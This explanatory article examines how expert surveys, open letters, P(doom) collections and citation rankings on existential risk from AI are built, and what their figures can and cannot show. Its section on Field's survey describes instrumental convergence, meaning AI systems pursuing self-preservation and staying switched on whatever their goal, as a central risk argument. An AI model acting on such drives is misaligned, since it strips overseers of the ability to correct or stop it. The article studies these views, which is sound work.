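# Expert surveys and expert rankings on AI risk: how they are made and what they show

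## What expert surveys and rankings are, and why AI risk relies on them

An expert survey is a questionnaire for people with knowledge of a field, who usually answer it once and without discussion. An expert ranking orders researchers by a count or score, such as how often colleagues cite them or how accurate their past forecasts were. Both are prominent in the argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People cite surveys as evidence that this worry is common or rare among AI researchers, and rankings as evidence that a particular researcher who raises or dismisses it is credible.

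Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call harm "catastrophic" if it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as precedents. They call outcomes "existential" if recovery is impossible: extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI systems, or a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. They write that such outcomes could come about if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, if AI systems pursued goals their developers never intended, or if societies handed over so much to machines that people gradually lost control of events.

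### Why nobody can check the estimates

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days can check those forecasts by counting how many of the days were wet. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to check them if it did. Humanity's survival so far is about as consistent with a 0.01% chance of extinction this century as with a 20% chance.

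One way around the problem is to look for a reference class, a group of past events that resemble the one in question. Freitas Groff (2023) tried several for extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) before 2070. The starting estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines and interprets the classes. Freitas Groff sees this as a non-speculative case for concern, but adds that most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above 50%. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so they leave most of the dispute unresolved.

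Other fields face the same shortage of data and also turn to experts. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to coastal ecosystems in New Zealand, notes that data on the likelihood and size of emerging risks are typically sparse, so policy has to rely on expert judgement. Turning a person's belief into a stated number is called elicitation. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends formal elicitation as one of the few options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

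People disagree about whether this works for AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such numbers are speculation made to look rigorous through "pseudo-quantification". They grant that by the time concrete evidence appears, it may be too late to act. Defenders of the numbers reply that "10%" communicates more than "possible", and that people must reason somehow about events without a clear reference class. Both sides can be right, because a number can express a belief precisely even if the belief is wrong. A survey median of 5% describes what researchers believe, and it is evidence about AI only if they know something relevant to the question.

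### Surveys, and two ways to average them

Claims about "what experts think" of AI risk come from five quite different kinds of source: surveys, forecasting panels, open letters, collections of quoted estimates, and rankings. Journalists often don't distinguish between them. In an article about an Anthropic researcher's resignation, Fortune (2026) cited within two paragraphs the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the personal estimate of Anthropic employee Evan Hubinger, and a letter with more than 1,300 signatures.

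Of the five, only a survey is designed to describe a whole population of researchers. Its organisers invite people from a list called the sampling frame, such as everyone who published at certain conferences. The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. A low rate matters when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. Statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias. Suppose organisers invite 1,000 researchers and 200 reply, of whom 100 call the risk serious. The reported figure is 50%. If only 80 of the 800 who did not reply agree, the figure for all 1,000 is 18%, which the organisers could not work out from the replies alone.

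Selection bias gets worse when a survey has no sampling frame, meaning a list of the population from which respondents are drawn. The organisers of a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI asked their audience a lightly changed version of a question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the largest of its kind at the time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, compared with a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers by AI researchers in the original survey. The changed wording, the answer format and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are also an unusual group.

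The researchers' median in that survey was 5%, less than a third of their mean, and newspapers quote either figure. The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order of size. The mean is their sum divided by their number. Take five invented answers to the question of how likely a catastrophe is:

0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 80%

The median is 5%, since two answers lie below it and two above. The mean is (0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 80) / 5 = 19.2%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried person had answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 7.2% and the median would still be 5%.

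Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean, 19%, is the probability to act on if each of the five is equally likely to be right and one has no other information. But either figure alone hides that one of the five thinks disaster is likely and another thinks it is impossible.

A forecasting panel questions fewer people than a broad survey but has them consider their answers more carefully. The group often includes superforecasters, whom organisers select for their unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Members give probabilities, and in many designs they read one another's arguments and revise their estimates. This discussion improves the answers but makes them less independent of one another. The results show the members' considered judgement, but not how common their views are in the field.

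### Open letters, and the missing denominator

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The first signatories included more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

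The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so the names are almost certainly genuine. But the list doesn't show what fraction of AI researchers agree with the statement, because nobody drew a sample and there is no public count of people who saw it and declined to sign. Some signatories also come from outside the field. Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes Bill Gates, a US congressman and a professor of constitutional law. A signature also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, since people who put the probability at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign in good conscience.

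The Center for AI Safety said its May 2023 statement was meant to open up discussion and to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the worst risks seriously. That is a more modest aim than counting how many experts held that view. The signatories' names are enough for it, because after the statement nobody could fairly say that only outsiders worried about extinction.

The same difficulty arose again in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The page listed 1,134 signatories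 on 28 July and 1,386 in a later version.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff who signed the letter. Trask counted the names on the page and divided by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. By this method, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 of 5,567), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind (199 of 10,219). The share across all three was about 4%.

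The Google figure shows how much such shares depend on the denominator. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, has nearly 200,000 employees. With that denominator, the same 199 signatures make up only 0.1%. Neither denominator fits well, because the list covers all of Google, and at least one signatory works in its cloud business.

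The employees on the list are not all researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list from 28 July, includes a recruiter, a public-sector account executive and a content producer alongside research scientists. Readers cannot sort all 1,134 entries by profession because 267 are anonymous.

Even an accurate share would be hard to interpret. The 96% who had not signed by the evening of publication day include people who had not seen the statement, people who share the worry but distrust the remedy, and people who think the danger is small. The signatures are ambiguous too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement publicly, which makes signing easier for their staff. Mowshowitz, a strong supporter, praised the wording because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face".

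Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus" across rival companies. This fairly describes the top of the list, where the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta appear together, and a shared request from so many senior people at competing firms deserves attention. But the list doesn't measure opinion across those firms' workforces, and it is even less informative about AI researchers at universities or at companies that build no frontier models.

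### Quoted estimates

Some collections gather individuals' numerical estimates of AI risk. These estimates are usually called P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, though people define the term differently. One much-used collection is the *List of p(doom) values*, maintained by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. It lists estimates from AI scientists alongside those of the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a co-founder of LinkedIn, a popular blogger and a head of the US Federal Trade Commission. The same column also includes survey averages, the risk from Russian roulette and the yearly risk of a shark attack.

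The individuals on the list have each publicly stated a number, or something near one. The list leaves out researchers who have never given an interview on the subject or who decline to name a figure, and they far outnumber the entries. An average of the column would therefore reflect the views of people who get quoted.

They were also answering different questions. PauseAI cautions that definitions differ and that speakers often leave out the time horizon. The first three figures below come from a 2026 Axios news report, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The fourth comes from a 2023 post by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI (the work of making AI systems do what people intend).

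| Person | Figure | Outcome | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none reported |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported |
| Paul Christiano | about 50% | humanity has irreversibly damaged its future | ten years from the building of powerful AI |

We can't tell from these figures alone whether Christiano or Hubinger is more worried about extinction. Christiano looks several times more pessimistic, but in the same post he put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%, and that estimate counts from whenever someone builds powerful AI.

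These distinctions are lost when others reuse the figures. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner used estimates from PauseAI's list to calibrate scenarios of growth and extinction. They call the numbers "guesstimates" and put both Hinton and Christiano at about 50%. Hinton's figure in Axios is different, and PauseAI records both a "kinda 50-50" remark about good outcomes for humanity and an earlier figure of 10%. Some people on these lists distrust the whole exercise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is near the top, co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, presents the signatories of the 2023 statement as expert opinion but also includes concerns about assigning a P(doom) at all.

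### Rankings

A ranking orders people by citations, by the h-index (a score that combines papers and citations) or by their record as forecasters. It contains no opinions about AI risk, but other people cite it to support them. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety advertised Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists. The credential is real, and it is a valid answer to critics who say that the people warning about AI do not understand the technology.

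Deferring to eminent experts does not settle who is right, because they disagree. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and PauseAI calls all three "godfathers of AI". Yet LeCun considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by an asteroid, while Hinton holds the opposite view.

The dispute over expert opinion on AI risk therefore comes down to three questions. The first is what AI researchers believe about the danger, after accounting for how the sample and the question wording affect survey results. The second is which researchers are experts on AI risk, given that *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. The third is how far a high rank of any kind justifies trusting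 what one person says about the risk.

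## Who counts as an expert on AI risk

No profession studies the whole question of whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone estimating the probability has to judge whether developers will build systems that outperform people at most work, whether such systems would pursue goals nobody intended, whether people would notice in time to stop them, and how companies and governments would behave under pressure. An engineer who trains large models knows a lot about how those models fail, but usually has no special knowledge of how governments act in an arms race. Survey organisers still have to choose whom to ask, and their choice can change the resulting estimate severalfold.

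### The candidates

The largest surveys ask people who publish machine-learning research. They know how current systems work and where the methods fall short. They are also easy to survey, because an organiser can list them from conference proceedings without first finding out what they think about risk. But people who are good at building a technology may not be good at foreseeing its effects. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, makes the comparison that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert (quoted in Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Most AI researchers specialise in a branch of the subject other than safety, such as computer vision.

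Eminent scientists can misjudge the future even of their own field. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard was also a physicist, so the example is a reason to distrust eminence but not technical knowledge.

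People who study AI safety have the most direct claim to expertise on AI risk, because it is the subject of their work. They know the arguments, the usual objections and the experiments on existing models. The objection to relying on them is that a person can master a body of thought that is mistaken, as a skilled astrologer has. This objection is weaker for safety research that runs experiments, because the results can contradict what the researcher expected. It is stronger for estimates of extinction risk, which no experiment can test directly.

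Unlike either group of researchers, forecasters with a proven record have had their accuracy measured, and their careers don't depend on the answer. But they earned that record on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, and it is unclear how far their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. The choice between forecasters and specialists matters because superforecasters' and domain experts' estimates of this risk differ by roughly a factor of ten, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

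Scholars of policy, economics and risk study questions that engineers tend to leave out, such as why competing firms cut corners or how accidents happen in organisations that run dangerous machinery. Their weakness is that they must take their technical premises from others, as the economists Growiec and Prettner did when they took their probabilities from PauseAI's list.

### Doing the work and being able to talk about it

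The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as competently as the people who do it. A person can have interactional expertise without contributory expertise.

The term came out of Collins's own fieldwork. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes how Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time. Collins could not do their experiments or their mathematics, but after nearly a decade answered technical questions well enough to pass as one of them in a test with expert judges. As concessions, the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove giveaways of style.

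An argument from 2000 illustrates the level of expertise involved. Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, told Collins that its 4-kilometre detectors needed no further basic research on noise, because a 40-metre prototype had already reached the required noise level and the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", a configuration that the large detectors would need. A reader of a good popular book on the subject would probably not have known to ask this. The prototype had not used power recycling, and Barish agreed that the new configuration could bring new noise, though only of a kind he considered routine to fix.

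By this standard an economist or a philosopher can have a well-informed opinion on AI risk without training a model. Science already depends on such people, since reviewers of papers and grant applications regularly judge work that they could not do themselves. But a few weeks of reading would not meet the standard. Someone who builds language models for a living has contributory expertise in machine learning but may have neither kind of expertise in the arguments about losing control of AI. Collins and Evans suggest that people ask themselves whether they could pass a test like Collins's, and which questions they would fail. A safety researcher might fail questions about the details of training a large model, and a machine-learning researcher might fail questions about the standard replies to "we can just switch it off".

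Some philosophers think the category of interactional expertise is too broad. *On interactional expertise* argues that Collins puts activists, journalists, critics and sociologists on the same footing as sources of knowledge, and that this weakens a useful concept. Collins and Evans share part of this worry. They warn against people using the term to justify a say in technical debates without other evidence that they have the expertise.

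Talking fluently with the members of a field gives a person at most the knowledge that the field has, which is a further limit in the case of AI risk. Gravitational-wave physicists had a detector that could prove them wrong, but nobody has a comparable way to check predictions of human extinction. There are contributory experts on training methods, on testing models for dangerous abilities and on arms control, but arguably none on the overall probability of extinction from AI.

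### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

An early survey shows how much the choice of group can matter. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent the same short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised. The second had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence and its risks, which Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The third was the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI, whom Müller and Bostrom took from a ranking by Microsoft Academic Search.

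Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist one day. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later gave the same term a more demanding definition. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

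| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Extremely good (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 28% | 24% |
| Greek Association for AI | 250 | 26 | 10% | 31% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 20% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 24% | 18% |

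The two conference groups knew the organisers. They replied far more often than the other groups and gave an average probability of existential catastrophe about three times as high, which raised the overall figure to 18%. Participants in the Oxford conferences, the most worried group, were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied. If each group were weighted by its invitations instead of its replies, the overall figure would be about 12%. The group results are more informative than either total, because there was no statistical reason to combine 250 Greek researchers with 100 highly cited authors.

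Müller and Bostrom describe the difference as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also report that the vast majority of participants at the Oxford conferences did technical work, so the labels don't fit well. Those participants stood out for their commitment to building general AI. They gave 52% probability to the two extreme outcomes, compared with 28% among the most cited authors. People who think of general AI as a practical goal may expect it to have large effects, good or bad.

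Some invited people objected to the survey itself. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, replied: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random and pressed them by personal email. Three responded, and their answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected advanced AI to come later. But three people are too few to support a conclusion, and the comparison covered only the timing of advanced AI, not whether non-respondents were less worried about it. On a scale from 0 to 9, respondents rated their expertise on technical AI at 6.3 on average and their expertise on the survey's questions at 5.9.

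### A dispute over the same kind of expert

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, challenged Bostrom's use of these results with a survey of a different group of leading researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the main American professional association for AI, wrote to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people with a long record of significant contributions. Eighty of them (41%) answered its single question, about when "we will achieve Superintelligence". None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

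Etzioni reasoned that anything more than 25 years off is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that most experts do not see AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that the survey had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell was himself one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was still worried. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. This is a fair reading of the data, but the group had only 29 authors, and the 15% figure includes outcomes well short of catastrophe.

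Etzioni's choice of experts was defensible. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had not picked its Fellows for their opinions on superintelligence, and they replied at a higher rate than the most cited authors had in Müller and Bostrom's survey. His argument was weaker where he inferred that the danger was small because superintelligence was far off. A person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and still fear it, so the two surveys' answers were compatible even though they led to opposite headlines.

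### What machine-learning researchers know about the safety literature

In a 2025 survey, Field asked how much AI experts know about AI safety, a question earlier organisers had left out. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship that funded the project. This last group made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% did safety research.

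The best-known result concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal is. Staying switched on, for example, would help a system with almost any task. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Most of the sample was therefore unfamiliar with one of the central arguments for AI risk. The paper's abstract overstates this unfamiliarity, because it gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea.

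But a vocabulary test is a rough measure of expertise. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and few would conclude that they know nothing about machine learning. Researchers can also understand an idea without knowing its name. For example, 51% of the sample agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

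Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives of its own. They knew more of the safety literature than those in the first and were more likely to work in safety. The two groups partly agreed, with 77% of the whole sample saying that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

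Based on this pattern, Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field's survey included a small test of the explanation, in which respondents read either a short argument for taking AI risk seriously or an ordinary news article, then rated the same statements again. Their views barely moved, and Field could not show that the readings had any effect, though a few minutes of reading gives people much less familiarity than knowing the research does.

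The small sample limits all of these findings. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points around the 21%. With only about ten safety researchers, one person's answer shifts that group's result by about ten points. The response rate was also only 10%, and people who already cared about safety may have been more willing to reply. If so, the real share of machine-learning researchers who know these ideas is lower than the survey found.

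### Surveys of the safety community

If machine-learning researchers know too little about safety arguments, one remedy is to survey the people who know them best. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations, and 44 of them replied. Respondents gave a median probability of 20% (mean about 30%) that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. They gave a median probability of 30% (mean about 40%) that this will happen because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended.

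Respondents disagreed widely. One put both probabilities at about 2%, and another put them at 98% and 96%. Answers also differed by employer. On the question about AI systems failing to do what people intended, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, while those who named another employer averaged 28%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Among respondents from those organisations, 58% did, and Bensinger published this result along with the failed prediction.

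Another survey from around the same time covered more organisations, and only one of its 75 respondents named MIRI as an employer. Its estimates were lower than Bensinger's, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%, even though it asked about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including deliberate misuse, which should have made them higher. Differences in the wording and answer format may explain part of this, but the results evidently also depend on which safety researchers an organiser contacts.

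A more recent survey covered attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, before the event, the organisers asked them for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the thousands of AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The two questions differ, but the comparison gives a rough sense of how much more worried the summit group was.

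The organisers cautioned that the respondents were a self-selected group who had probably already concluded that these risks deserve attention. One critic argued that the invitations favoured a single school of thought, which the critic estimated to be perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means, so the median of 25% is not a median estimate of extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but did not think disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad.

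### When people choose a field because of what they believe

People who fear an AI catastrophe have a reason to go into safety research and a reason to avoid building more capable systems. This sorting can create a large gap between the two professions' risk estimates even if neither job teaches people anything about the risk. In a hypothetical group of 100 students, 10 put the risk at 50%, 30 put it at 10% and 60 put it at 2%, for an average of 9.2%. If the 10 most worried students and 5 of the moderately worried ones go into safety research while the other 85 build AI systems, a survey would find an average estimate of 37% among the safety researchers and 4% among the builders.

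The gap between safety researchers' and builders' views can widen over time. Safety researchers who decide that the danger is small may move to other work, and builders who become frightened may quit. Those who stay work with colleagues who agree with them. Each group also has some financial stake in its answer, since safety researchers' funding would fall if the danger turned out to be imaginary, and builders' salaries would fall if governments found it serious enough to halt development.

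In Field's survey, safety researchers scored 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, and respondents in industry scored 3.6. This gap may exist because worried people chose safety research or because safety research gave people good reasons to worry. Surveys to date can't distinguish between these explanations. That would require questioning the same people before they choose a career and again several years later.

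People's views on AI risk may also not neatly determine whether they work on building AI. The Oxford conference participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey wanted to build general AI, yet they were the most worried of the four groups. A conference on AI risks at the same event may have contributed, but the result still shows that people can work towards powerful AI without thinking it safe.

Even if sorting explained the entire gap, it would not show which side is right. A geologist who takes a job monitoring a volcano because it looked dangerous may still be right about the danger. A belief is as good as the reasons for it, whether it came before the career or after. But sorting does undermine the argument from numbers, because a count of worried safety researchers mostly measures how many people found the case for danger convincing and leaves out those who examined it and were not convinced.

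The same applies to builders who are not worried. A researcher's lack of worry is evidence against the case for danger if they have studied that case and found a flaw in it, but not if they have never looked at it. Field's results suggest that many machine-learning researchers have not looked closely, so their lack of worry is weaker evidence than it would be if they had. Similarly, a safety researcher who adopted a high estimate from respected colleagues adds little to their evidence. An ideal survey would count only people who had worked through the arguments for themselves, but no organiser has a reliable way to identify them.

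### Language models as respondents

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk published a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers, a new kind of respondent. The survey used the exact wording of the AI Impacts question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The same model often gave a different number when asked again, so Kauk averaged five runs for each. The median estimate was 10.0%. The middle 90% of the models' estimates ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

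The agreement among the 241 language models may reflect a common source rather than a consensus of experts. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably included the published survey results, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Their typical answer of 10% also lies between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16%, about where a blend of published figures would fall. By the standard of Collins and Evans, language models look like natural candidates for interactional expertise, since they have learned the language of many fields without practising them. But if they are repeating a common source, asking 241 of them gives hardly more information than asking a few. Kauk does not regard the answers as independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans.

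Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as mere repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates: the figure for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the low end of the price range to 13.2% at the high end. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same best estimate but a higher upper limit. Earlier research also indicates that language models have some knowledge of themselves and can, for example, predict to some degree which questions they will answer correctly. If more capable models are better at judging what systems like them can do, their estimates might contain information that no human survey does. But the pattern could also have more ordinary explanations, such as differences in training data or in how developers shaped the models' opinions.

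Collins himself doubts that written text is enough. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to the gravitational-wave physicists, to whom Collins had once sent a professionally written paper attacking the standard method of detection. The physicists decided not to study it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style put them off. Experts learn to make such judgements largely by talking to one another, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models have no access to those conversations. Their argument is about how models judge which unsettled claims to take seriously, so success on problems with checkable answers does not refute it.

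The argument is weaker for AI risk than for physics, because researchers conduct much of the AI risk debate in public essays and comment threads that models can learn from. Models are less likely to have seen what staff at AI companies tell each other about unreleased systems, which a well-placed human expert might know. Kauk suggests a more direct test, which is to train models without the published estimates and see whether their answers change. If these models still gave answers near 10%, they could not simply be repeating the polls, although they would still have learned about AI from people's essays and arguments.

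## How the largest surveys of AI researchers are run and who answers them

Kauk took the question for the language models from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which is also the source of the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16%. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the 2022 and 2023 rounds and appeared in a journal in October 2025.

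In the same month Grace published AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, which describes the 2024 results as coming soon. In January 2026 AI Impacts still listed no 2024 results on its blog. The latest available answers therefore date from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT, and are best read as a record of what researchers thought then.

### From published papers to email addresses

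The sampling frame for the 2023 round was everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (machine-learning conferences), at AAAI or IJCAI (broader AI conferences), or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. The earlier rounds had used only NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of those authors because it was sharing the addresses with another survey team.

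One paper is enough to qualify, so the frame includes doctoral students as well as famous professors. It leaves out engineers who build AI systems but do not publish. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that it also leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics. AI Impacts found that authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two, but none of the four specialises in ethics, so the finding does not address Mitchell's objection.

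The organisers took names from the published papers, then looked for matching email addresses in those papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere. The numbers shrank at each step:

| Stage of the 2023 survey | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected from papers | about 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Email address worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
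| Finished | 2,650 |

The published response rate of 15% is 2,778 divided by 18,459. If the denominator included everyone on the original list, the rate would be just under 13%.

Before the main mailing, AI Impacts tested the effect of payment by offering people at 5% of the addresses $50, or a charitable donation of the same value, and people at another 5% nothing. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment came to nearly $190 an hour. Most people received their invitation on 15 October, followed by four reminders, and the survey closed on 24 October.

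The $50 payment raises the number of replies and also draws in people with no particular interest in the future of AI, who would otherwise have little reason to fill in the questionnaire. For a similar reason, the invitation was vague, giving the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk.

### Why only some respondents saw each question

AI Impacts had far more questions than anyone would answer in 15 minutes, so it sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Each respondent got four of the 39 questions about when AI would be able to do a particular task, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and each task received around 250 estimates.

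The survey used the same procedure for extinction. It first asked everyone about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", much as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Near the end, the survey also gave each respondent one of three differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About half the respondents received the plainest version, and 1,321 answered it. The other two versions received 661 and 655 answers.

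Only 655 of the survey's 2,778 respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because each person was randomly shown one of three extinction questions. According to AI Impacts, 95% of respondents answered one of the three and 97% answered the question about long-run effects, so readers who conclude that the rest refused are mistaken. Random assignment makes each smaller group a fair sample of the people who took the survey, but it reduces precision. For the version with 1,321 answers, a reported share of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. In 2022, only 149 people answered that version, and the margin was about eight points.

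### Turning thousands of answers into one forecast

To combine the answers about extinction, the analysts took the median and the mean of the percentages people typed. They discarded only two answers, which were below 0 or above 100.

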